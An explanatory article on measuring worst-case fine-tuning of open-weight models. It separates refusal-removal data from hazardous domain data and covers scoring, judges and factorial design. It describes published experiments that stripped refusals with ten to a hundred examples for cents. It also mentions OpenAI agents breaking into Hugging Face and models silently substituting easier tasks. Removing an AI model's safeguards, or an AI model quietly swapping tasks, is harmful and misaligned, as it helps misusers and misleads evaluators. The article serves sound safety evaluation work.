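# Combining refusal-removal data and domain data in worst-case fine-tuning of open-weight models

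## Why worst-case fine-tuning uses two kinds of data

Worst-case fine-tuning is further training of an open-weight AI model to estimate how dangerous a capable misuser could make it. An assessor alters the model much as an attacker would, then tests the altered version in a hazardous field such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The training can use two kinds of data. Compliance data reward the model for answering requests its developer trained it to refuse. Domain data are texts, questions or tasks from the hazardous field, used to raise the model's skill in it. Assessors use both because a misuser can face two separate obstacles. The model may refuse to help, or it may lack the skill to help.

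### Open weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what it has learned. A company that keeps its weights closed, as Anthropic does with Claude, runs the model on its own computers, so it can see misuse and ban the accounts responsible. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run on their own hardware and change. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026), the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others supervise all your dealings with it.

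Being able to download a model is useful, including for security work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Input and output filters don't help much either, because whoever runs the model can turn them off.

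Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, on a smaller and more specific set of data. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a request with a target answer. Write θ for the model's weights, u for a request and a for its target answer. The training looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum over all the examples as small as possible:

Σ −log p(a | u; θ + Δθ)

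Here p is the probability the model assigns to the target answer, so a smaller sum means the target answers have become more likely. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in this form, with one more term for the system prompt. The formula doesn't depend on what the answers are about, so the same procedure can teach a model to refuse requests, to stop refusing them, or to name the parts of a clock.

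Reinforcement learning works without target answers. The model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can be a program that checks a result, a person, or a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. (With people's preferences as the source of the scores, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

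After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model does not reliably refuse requests of any kind. Developers then train it to refuse, using both examples in which the right answer is a refusal and rewards for refusing what their policies forbid. By then the model already has most of its knowledge, which, as Casper and colleagues note, comes from pretraining and is hard to remove later. A model that refuses to explain something may therefore still contain the information needed to explain it.

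### Two obstacles, and data for each

The released model is the model as its developer publishes it, with its refusals intact. This is close to what a misuser of a closed model would face, but a misuser of an open model can modify it further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that safety reports on open models report how often the released model refuses, when a determined attacker won't leave it as released. Their OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the name "malicious fine-tuning" for worst-case fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

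So a low hazard score for the released model is accurate but can still mislead. It omits what Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, named the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The safety gap includes what a misuser gains by removing the safeguards, but not what they might gain by then teaching the model something new. An assessor who wants the worst case must also consider that further gain.

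A model may fail to help a misuser because it refuses a request it could answer correctly, or because it tries to answer and gets it wrong. Compliance data address the first problem, and they need not contain any expertise because they only change the model's habit of refusing. Domain data address the lack of skill, so they must contain the relevant knowledge, such as virology if the model is to learn virology. A misuser who faces only refusal needs some examples of compliance and a modest amount of computing. Overcoming a lack of skill requires good material from the field, and perhaps enough knowledge of the field to recognise it.

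The first obstacle, refusal, is larger in some models than in others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, gave 52 models from ten developers prompts on dangerous biological topics. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all of them, but even the best-scoring open-weight model refused less than half. Anyone who downloads such a model can get many attempted answers without altering it. Testing the unaltered model therefore understates the danger by less than it would for a model that always refuses, but it still doesn't show how much the model could learn from domain data.

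### The experiments of 2023

In October 2023, two groups showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of data can remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could alter only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested both models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that scored 5.

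| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 10 harmful examples | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. Qi and colleagues took the result as a sign that safety training at the time changed models only superficially. However, the percentages measure how often responses scored 5 for breaking the rules, and a response can score 5 even if its technical content is entirely wrong.

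*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment on eight open models from five organisations, each fine-tuned on 100 examples. The models broke the rules on between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions before the fine-tuning, and on at least 98% afterwards. The test questions came from three categories that were left out of the training examples, so the models can't just have memorised the answers. They had learned a habit of answering that carried over to new categories. Meta, by comparison, had used about 100,000 examples to make its Llama-2 models safe.

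General ability barely moved. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 55.8 on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before the fine-tuning and 55.1 after it, and the other models showed similarly small changes in one direction or the other. That fits the picture of a refusal as something laid over knowledge that stays where it was. (Standard tests of mathematics and reading are not tests of hazardous skill, so the picture needs checking there separately.)

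*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, combined the two kinds of data. The researchers started from a version of Meta's Llama-2-70B that other developers had already fine-tuned to stop refusing, and trained it further on published virology papers. They then invited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to a hackathon at MIT. They asked the participants to pose as openly malicious users and find out whether they could obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers thought was a relatively safe choice because most people alive today have some immunity to its descendants. Each participant could question two models side by side, the released one and the one with both kinds of training.

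The released model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered model almost always tried to answer them. All but one participant said the altered model was much more helpful. Nobody managed in one to three hours to gather everything they would have needed, although one person came very close.

Gopal and colleagues write that the extra training on virology papers "did not appreciably increase the accuracy or capabilities" of the altered model. They add that the released model already had the same capabilities, which a patient user could reach with jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Both observations suggest that the main obstacle was the released model's refusals.

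But the hackathon can't confirm it. Participants never used the intermediate version, which had lost its refusals but had not yet been trained on virology papers, so their enthusiasm for the altered model could in principle be due to either kind of data. The finding about the virology papers rests on the researchers' own impression, without reported scores, and concerns one inexpensive run on one 2023 model. Removing the refusals cost about $200 and the virology training about $20, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million in rented computing to train such a model from scratch. Finding no benefit from a $20 run is weak evidence about what a well-funded team could add with better material.

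### Where matters stand in 2026

Refusals are still easy to remove. Steph Guerra leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute, and her team recently evaluated several open-weight models. In an interview RAND published in October 2026, she said that the models' capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She gave no figure for the cost. She also said that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, and that the attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release a biological agent.

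On the technical side, Casper and colleagues similarly argue in their review that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so tamper-resistant training can at most make this laborious.

Testing of open-weight models still needs to improve. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open release, and checked 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 against them. One family met all four, but most met none.

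### One score, two possible causes

Training on both kinds of data makes the assessment more thorough, but the final hazard score alone doesn't show how much of any increase comes from removing refusals and how much from added skill. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, attribute their model's gains in biology to both.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model to refuse questions about clock repair. On a test of 100 such questions, the released model gets 10 right and refuses most of the rest. An assessor then fine-tunes it on both compliance data and clock-repair manuals, and it gets 60 right. The assessor can't tell from these two scores how much the manuals contributed. The model may have learned enough about clocks in pretraining to answer all 60 questions once it stopped refusing, in which case the manuals added nothing. Or it may have been able to answer only 15 without its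 refusals and learned to answer the other 45 from the manuals.

The assessor can't settle it from the labels on the data either. In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on an ordinary, harmless instruction-following dataset. The share of responses with the top harmfulness grade still rose, from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on clock manuals might likewise weaken a model's refusal to discuss clocks, as the compliance data is meant to do. A compliance example that contains a full and correct answer also teaches a little of the subject.

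The developer needs to know which explanation is true, because the remedies differ. If the model knew the 60 answers all along, more refusal training of the usual kind would lower the released model's score but might not change the worst case, because a hundred examples can remove the refusals. Keeping clock-repair texts out of the pretraining data would address the knowledge itself, though Casper and colleagues report mixed results for such filtering, with better ones where developers filtered out whole scientific domains. If the manuals taught the model most of what it now knows, the pretraining data contains little to filter, and removing the refusals alone would have raised the score only from 10 right answers to 15. The danger then depends on how easily a misuser can get the manuals and how well the model learns from them.

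## Scoring refusals separately from wrong answers

The released model in the clock-repair example answered 10 of 100 questions correctly and refused most of the rest. Its raw score is 10%, the share of all test questions it answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures. An assessor needs two more figures to see how much of a low raw score comes from refusals. The answer rate is the share of questions the model attempts, and the refusal-corrected score is the share of attempted questions it answers correctly.

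If a test has N questions, and the model attempts A of them and gets C right, the raw score is C/N, the answer rate is A/N and the refusal-corrected score is C/A. Multiplying the answer rate by the corrected score cancels A, so:

raw score = answer rate × refusal-corrected score

Very different models can therefore have the same raw score. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 60 right scores 42% (60% × 70%). So does a model that answers all 100 and gets 42 right (100% × 42%). Compliance data could raise the first model's score by raising its answer rate, but the second model already answers every question. A model that refuses every question scores zero however much it knows, as OpenAI's gpt-oss did on one test. Its corrected score is then 0/0, which is undefined.

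### When the model refuses the hardest questions

The corrected score is a good estimate of what the model would score if it stopped refusing only if the refused questions are about as hard for the model as the ones it attempted. Suppose the able model refused the 40 hardest questions on the clock test. An assessor then removes its refusals without changing its knowledge, and it gets 50 of the 100 right.

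| Questions | Right before removal | Right after removal |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 it attempted from the start | 42 | 42 |
| The 40 hardest | 0 (all refused) | 8 |
| All 100 | 42 | 50 |

The corrected score falls from 70% to 50%, although the model lost no skill. It still gets the same 42 questions right, and it now gets 8 of the hard ones right too. An assessor who looked only at the corrected scores could easily conclude that removing the refusals had damaged the model, especially since that does sometimes happen. The fair comparison uses the same 60 questions both times, and on those the score stays at 70%.

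The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Write a for the answer rate, s for the score on the attempted questions and r for the score the model would get on the refused ones. Without refusals the model would score a·s + (1 − a)·r, and the corrected score s exceeds this by

(1 − a)(s − r)

which here is 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The error vanishes if the model refuses nothing or if s and r are equal. If the model refuses the questions it would have found easiest, the corrected score is too low instead.

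Before removing the refusals, the assessor doesn't know r. If the model's other answers stay the same, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 42%, if it gets none of the 40 refused questions right, to 82%, if it gets them all right. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate.

Refusals can make scores hard to compare in real assessments. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. The model scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 had higher corrected scores, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If Opus 4 had answered every question, its score could have been anywhere in a range more than 90 points wide, so its higher corrected score is hardly evidence that it knows more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio's charts show results with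 many refusals as transparent points and add a warning sign when the refusal rate is above 90%.

Even a modest refusal rate can make it unclear which model would rank higher without refusals. On World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2% and refused about 16% of the questions. By the identity, its raw score was about 48%, and without refusals it could have scored anything from 48% to 64%. GPT-5.5's score of 53.2% falls inside that range.

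The questions a model refuses aren't reliably the hardest or the most dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, using 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard in the attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The researchers think the models mostly refused because of wording, since the routine tasks were full of terms like "pathogen". A score corrected for refusals may therefore leave out questions because of their vocabulary, and an assessor can't assume in advance whether it will be too high or too low.

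### GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards

Testing a version that doesn't refuse removes most of this uncertainty. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's flagship model that share a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but have different safeguards. One version ran without the system-level classifiers, separate programs that block hazardous biology requests. A "railfree" version had no biological safeguards at either the system or the model level. Other versions had the full safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

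SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also uses the term "railfree", or "helpful-only", for refusal-removed models that have lost their outside filters as well. GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model, but the same comparison makes sense for open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without classifiers, so the version with its classifiers off and its trained refusals intact is the closest match to a released open-weight model.

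On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, the initial version without classifiers had a corrected score of about 61%, roughly three points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra. That version scored about the same on an updated test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. SecureBio plotted four pre-release versions on the original test, and all scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. These scores are consistent with the expectation that versions built on one checkpoint have similar skill. But SecureBio points out that the scores measure performance on the questions a model answered, not how much help a user would get with the normal safeguards in place.

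The versions differed sharply on a test of whether an agent can get past screening of synthetic DNA orders. The railfree version refused nothing and scored 69.8%. The initial version without classifiers refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models in that configuration had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The three versions with full safeguards also refused every request.

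A corrected score can't describe a version that refuses everything, so only the versions that attempted the task show anything about the model's skill at it. The full-safeguard results also don't show whether the model itself would have refused, because system-level classifiers blocked the requests before they reached it. Wintermute and colleagues therefore count system-level blocks separately from the model's own refusals. GPT-5.5's filters blocked 40% of their routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. An assessor who tests an open-weight model through a company's hosted service should do the same, because only the model's own refusals come with the downloaded weights.

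Failed runs also need their own category. Of the 5,136 runs that Wintermute and colleagues started, 509 produced nothing they could score. Counting a failed run as a refusal lowers the answer rate, and counting it as a wrong answer lowers the corrected score, even though the failure doesn't show whether the model would have refused or answered wrongly.

### Refusal, harmfulness and usefulness

To calculate an answer rate, assessors must classify every response, and they usually use an automated judge to do it. Some judges check whether the model refused, while others check whether the response contains material that a safety policy forbids. Neither kind checks whether the response is correct and therefore useful. The harmfulness scores that Qi and colleagues reported had the same limitation.

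In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data such as school mathematics, science questions and general instructions. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests from four sets of safety questions and used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to label each response as harmful or not. For the models trained on general instructions, they also used a second classifier to label whether each response complied with the request.

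Compliance was generally more common than harm, so the models often gave safe answers without refusing. For the smallest model, harmfulness could fall during training while compliance rose. An assessor's conclusion about whether that model was getting safer would then have depended on which judge they used.

The results for multiple-choice data are more worrying for worst-case fine-tuning. After training on school science questions that take a single letter as the answer, the models tended to answer every question with a letter, including the safety questions. Llama Guard classified many of these responses as unsafe. In the best-scoring run for Qwen-3-4B, accuracy on the science questions rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, and measured harmfulness on the safety questions rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. For Qwen-3-8B, measured harmfulness rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the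 outputs behind such jumps, they found incoherent text and unreliable classifications, so the higher scores reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

Domain data often come as multiple-choice questions, so the same thing could happen in an assessment of a hazardous field. A model might appear to have lost its refusals when it has lost the ability to write a paragraph. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a separate language model, because very high values suggest incoherence. Reading some of the responses is also a good idea.

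The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of judge. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on one of the four question sets and more harmful on another, even though the general trend during training was similar across the sets.

Refusal rates are a poor guide to how dangerous different models are. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared language models' refusal rates with their rates of harmful biological output, using the share of valid biological output as a measure of capability. More capable models produced more harmful output even after the researchers controlled for refusals (a partial rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Excluding models that refused nearly everything, those with higher refusal rates also produced more harmful output. This is probably because more capable models partially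 refuse more requests but produce more plausible harmful material when they comply.

### Answers that only appear to comply

Some responses look like attempts but withhold what the user asked for. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, call this pseudo-compliance. In their example, a user asks how to shoot a goal in football. The model apologises, says it has no body and can't shoot goals, then offers general tips on practising.

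To find out how often judges miss such cases, Kim and Kim collected 550 responses from one fine-tuned model to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to terminate a computer program. Five graduate students labelled the responses under strict rules that count a superficially helpful response as a refusal if it withholds the core information. The researchers then measured how well three automated judges agreed with these labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

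| Judge | Compliance on XSTest-Safe questions | Compliance on OKTest questions | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, lenient rules | 81% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Language model, strict rules | 71% | 60% | 0.81 |
| WildGuard classifier | 79% | 68% | 0.60 |
| Human evaluators | 74% | 58% | – |

On the OKTest questions, the lenient judge's answer rate is 17 points above the human one, and this error carries over into the corrected score. If a model's raw score is 42%, dividing it by an answer rate of 75% gives a corrected score of 56%, while dividing it by 58% gives 72%. The lenient judge would make the model look less skilled because it counts disguised refusals as failed attempts.

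No two students labeled the same response, so we can't tell from the study how often two people would agree. This check also used only one model's responses. Still, the gap between the two sets of rules is large, and both used the same underlying language model.

Yes-or-no labels also work badly for partial answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorted the responses of 19 models to 141 protein-design requests into five classes. Full compliance made up 52.8%, partial compliance 15.8%, indirect refusal 1.1%, direct refusal 29.1% and empty or off-topic responses 1.3%. The refusal rate is 30.2% if it includes only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% if it includes everything short of full compliance. Half of the 18 frontier models hedged but still helped with requests at the highest risk level, which a simple refusal rate does not show.

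Responses in which a model says it can't do something are also hard to score. RefusalBench labels these separately from responses in which the model says it shouldn't. The response alone doesn't show whether the model is really unable, but if a version with refusals removed answers the question correctly, the claim is probably false.

Models can also refuse and then help anyway. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on a series of protein-design tasks, the model often declined, proposed a less sensitive alternative and worked on that, sometimes producing an answer that satisfied the original task. On one task every run contained a refusal, yet the raw score was above zero. On several tasks the raw score was higher than the answer rate. Under the identity that is impossible, since a corrected score can't exceed 100%. The identity assumes that refusals earn nothing, and here some of them earned points.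 The full formula is

raw score = a·s + (1 − a)·q

where a is the answer rate, s the average score on the attempts and q the average score of the responses labelled as refusals. The simple identity holds when q is zero, and it works for partial credit too if C stands for total points instead of right answers.

SecureBio excluded every run with a refusal statement from its corrected scores for these tasks, even if the run went on to earn points. This keeps the definition of refusal consistent, but it can discard real help, because someone trying to misuse a model can ignore the refusal statement and use what follows it. An assessor estimating the worst case should therefore keep both the points and the refusal label, and report q.

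When a model substitutes an easier task, the change is harder to notice if the model doesn't mention it. In SecureBio's DNA-screening test, GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the high-risk sequence with a harmless one and carried on helping. SecureBio notes that this can reduce the direct risk, but that the resulting advice might still work for harmful sequences. Similarly, a model asked how to mend a striking clock might explain how to mend a simpler one without mentioning the change. A grader who checks only whether the instructions are correct would pass this response, while marking it wrong would understate the model's knowledge. Graders can avoid both errors by scoring the response against the task as set and recording the substitution separately. A specialist can then decide how much of the advice applies to the original task.

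### Checking the judge against people

Assessors can measure a judge's errors by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of responses. For a judge that flags harmful compliance, precision is the share of flagged responses that people also labeled harmful. Recall is the share of human-labeled harmful responses that the judge flagged. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a purpose-built classifier and three general language models on 596 human-labeled responses. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The language models had precisions from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

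For every 100 responses that the human labellers considered harmful, a judge flags 100 × recall ÷ precision responses. The classifier flagged about 117, 97 of them correctly. The language-model judge with the lowest recall flagged only six or seven. Both judges scored the same responses, so the difference comes from the judges rather than the model under test.

A common remedy is to multiply the number of flagged responses by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges substantially overestimate attack success compared with human checks, and that this correction gives more realistic estimates. But the correction doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed. If 100 responses were harmful and the judge had a recall of 0.06, the corrected count would be only 6, so the assessor must also divide by recall.

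A judge's precision and recall can change when the responses change. On the harmful requests it was designed for, Kim and Kim's lenient judge classified 118 of 120 responses correctly in a check, but it agreed only moderately with people on pseudo-compliance. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so a judge that does well on the released model's plain refusals may do badly on the altered model's odd or incomplete answers. Part of the training's apparent effect would then be judge error. The assessor needs human labels for responses from each version of the model to rule this out.

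Agreement between several judges is useful but can't replace those labels. Weidener and colleagues used the same three judges for 18 of their 19 models. A separate pair scored the remaining model because it came from the same company as one of the three judges. The three judges agreed closely (an average of 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In 256 of the 257 cases that the researchers flagged for strong disagreement, the majority label was some kind of refusal or non-response, so the judges mostly disagreed about which kind it was. But three judges can all make the same mistake, and a human expert reviewed only a sample of the flagged cases. The researchers also compared the judges with a simple search for refusal phrases on 150 responses. The two methods agreed on 97.3%, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase search had missed.

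### Tests that draw no refusals

These difficulties don't arise on tests where the model attempts every question. GPT-5.5 refused nothing on the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out overtly hazardous material, and scored 52.0%. With no refusals, the raw and corrected scores are equal, and neither can be skewed by which questions the model answers. If fine-tuning changes the score on such a test without causing new refusals, the change must be in accuracy.

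The same test can't show how much refusals were limiting performance. An assessor who used it to compare a released model with a refusal-removed one might find no difference and wrongly conclude that compliance data don't matter. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of the attempts at SecureBio's earlier DNA-screening task, and had high refusal rates on most of SecureBio's protein-design tasks. An assessment therefore needs some questions that the released model refuses and others, on related skills, that it answers freely.

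Assessors have to check which questions each model refuses. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, which covers ordinary laboratory techniques, GPT-5.5 answered every question, while Claude Opus 4 refused more than half.

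## Choosing which versions of the model to compare

To find out what each kind of data contributed, an assessor has to compare the answer rates and corrected scores of model versions that differ only in their training data. A full comparison needs four versions: the released model, one trained on compliance data only (the refusal-removed model), one trained on domain data only, and one trained on both.

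Medical researchers test pairs of treatments in the same way and call this a 2 × 2 factorial design. The *Consensus Statement for Protocols of Factorial Randomized Trials* lists the same four groups: patients who get both treatments, the first treatment and a control, the second treatment and a control, or two controls.

### Separate effects and the interaction

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse most questions about piano tuning. The released model attempts 25% of test questions and gets 40% of those right. The questions it refuses are as hard as the ones it attempts. Fine-tuning on compliance data raises the answer rate to 100% without changing accuracy, and fine-tuning on domain data raises accuracy to 50% without changing the answer rate.

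| Version | Answer rate | Refusal-corrected score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Compliance data only | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Domain data only | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Both | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The separate effect of one kind of data is the score of the version trained on it alone, minus the score of the released model. That is 30 points for the compliance data and 2.5 points for the domain data. The two add up to 32.5 points, but the version trained on both gained 40. The interaction is the difference:

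interaction = both − compliance only − domain only + released

which here is 50 − 40 − 12.5 + 10 = 7.5 points. A negative interaction would mean that the two kinds of data together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects.

Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, distinguishes interaction between two interventions from cases in which a researcher makes one intervention and compares its effect between existing groups, such as people born in different countries. An assessor controls both the refusal-removal data and the domain data, so the first definition applies.

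### Why the interaction depends on the scale

In the example, the domain data raised accuracy from 40% to 50% with or without the compliance data, so the model did not learn more about pianos once it had stopped refusing. The 7.5 points are therefore not a sign that the two kinds of data reinforced each other.

The extra points appear because the raw score is the answer rate multiplied by the corrected score. Write a₀ and a₁ for the answer rate without and with compliance data, and s₀ and s₁ for the corrected score without and with domain data. The interaction is then

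a₁s₁ − a₁s₀ − a₀s₁ + a₀s₀ = (a₁ − a₀)(s₁ − s₀)

or 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075. Better accuracy is simply worth more to a model that attempts every question than to one that attempts a quarter of them.

The interaction disappears if the assessor compares ratios. Compliance data multiply the raw score by 4 whether or not the model has had domain training (from 10 to 40, or from 12.5 to 50). Domain data multiply it by 1.25 in either case (from 10 to 12.5, or from 40 to 50). The two factors multiply to 5, which is exactly how much the score rose overall. The usual measure of interaction on the ratio scale is

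(both × released) ÷ (compliance only × domain only)

and it equals 1 when there is none. Here it is 500 ÷ 500 = 1.

In epidemiology, whether two causes interact can depend on the scale used. Teaching slides from the University of California, San Francisco (2017) give an example in which the risk of a disease is 2% with neither cause, 4% or 5% with one of them and 10% with both. The interaction is 3 percentage points on the additive scale, but the ratio measure is exactly 1, meaning no interaction on the multiplicative scale. If the 4% becomes 7%, the additive interaction falls to zero and the ratio measure to 0.57. According to the glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, whenever both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. It therefore makes little sense for an assessor to ask whether there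 was an interaction without naming a scale.

An assessor using statistical software can make this choice without noticing. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes a harmless experiment with two factors, including whether a model could search the web. The researchers tested every prompt under every combination of the factors and estimated the interaction with a standard statistical model for right-or-wrong outcomes. That model uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On that scale, the piano example has an interaction again. The odds are 1/9 for the released model, 2/3 with compliance data, 1/7 with domain data and 1 with both, so the measure is about 1.17.

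The right scale depends on the question. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, recommends the additive scale for public health, where absolute numbers of cases matter, and the multiplicative scale where causes act at successive stages. The stages are successive here because a model has to attempt a question before it can get it right. Percentage points are therefore suited to measuring how much more dangerous a model has become, and ratios are better for checking whether the two kinds of data reinforced each other. But even a ratio measure of 1 doesn't prove how the training worked. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither scale identifies a particular biological mechanism, and the same caution is sensible for language models.

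An interaction of zero can also be misleading. Domain training may weaken refusals by itself, as even harmless data did in experiments by Qi and colleagues. If the piano manuals alone raised the answer rate from 25% to 40%, the version with domain data only would score 20%, and the interaction would be 50 − 40 − 20 + 10 = 0. Yet the effects of the two kinds of data would overlap, because the compliance data would remove refusals that the manuals could also have removed. In this example, the overlap cancels the gain from multiplication. It is visible in the ratio measure, which falls to 0.625, and more directly in the four answer rates.

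Assessors should therefore publish all four raw scores, along with their answer rates and corrected scores. In *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, Knol and VanderWeele (2012) write that papers often give too little information for readers to judge an interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale, and they offer template tables for presenting it.

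### How much credit the domain data get

In the original example the total gain is 40 points. The share that belongs to the domain data depends on the order in which the assessor counts the two kinds of data. (This is an order of counting. The order of training is a separate matter.)

| Order of counting | Credit to domain data | Credit to compliance data |
|---|---|---|
| Domain data first | 2.5 | 37.5 |
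| Domain data second | 10 | 30 |
| Average of the two orders | 6.25 | 33.75 |

Every row adds up to 40. The average gives each kind of data its separate effect plus half the interaction. It is the simplest case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the gains of a joint effort.

Researchers who run factorial trials often calculate the same average in a different way. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* describes the usual "at the margins" analysis, which compares everyone who received a treatment with everyone who didn't. In the example, the two versions with domain data average 31.25% and the two without it average 25%, a difference of 6.25 points. The method is efficient because every group helps measure both treatments, but it assumes that the treatments don't interact. *Factorial versus multi‐arm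 multi‐stage designs for clinical trials with multiple treatments* simulated trials in which two treatments did nothing alone but interacted when combined, and found that false positives became notably more common.

The average doesn't describe what would happen to any actual model, though it is a reasonable way to divide the total. Domain data add 2.5 points to a model that still refuses and 10 points to one that doesn't. For a worst-case assessment, 10 is the more useful figure, because someone who makes the effort to collect hazardous domain data will probably remove the refusals as well. The 2.5-point figure applies to someone who fine-tunes the released model on piano manuals for ordinary reasons and never tries to change its refusals. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity could likewise produce dangerous skill as a by-product.

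An assessor can also report the interaction separately, splitting the 40 points into 30 for compliance data, 2.5 for domain data and 7.5 for the interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2018) suggest that attributing effects to interactions can help when nobody can act on the main cause directly. A developer of open-weight models is in roughly that position, since it can't stop people from removing refusals. If it could somehow keep them from getting the domain data, it would prevent 10 of the 40 points, the 2.5 for domain data and the 7.5 for the interaction.

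### What a missing version hides

Training extra versions costs money, and many assessments leave one out. What the assessor loses depends on which one it is.

| Missing version | What the other three still show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Released | What each kind of data adds to the other (10 and 37.5) | The total gain, either separate effect, the interaction |
| Compliance data only | The total gain (40), domain data alone (2.5) | Compliance data alone, what domain data add once refusals are gone, the interaction |
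| Domain data only | The total gain (40), compliance data alone (30), what domain data add once refusals are gone (10) | Domain data alone, the interaction |
| Both | Each separate effect (30 and 2.5) | The worst-case score, the total gain, the interaction |

Attribution is hardest when the assessor leaves out the version trained only on compliance data. As in the clock-repair example, the assessor then can't tell how much the model could already do once it stopped refusing, and the score for the version trained only on domain data isn't enough to work it out. The hackathon that Gopal and colleagues ran left out the compliance-only version.

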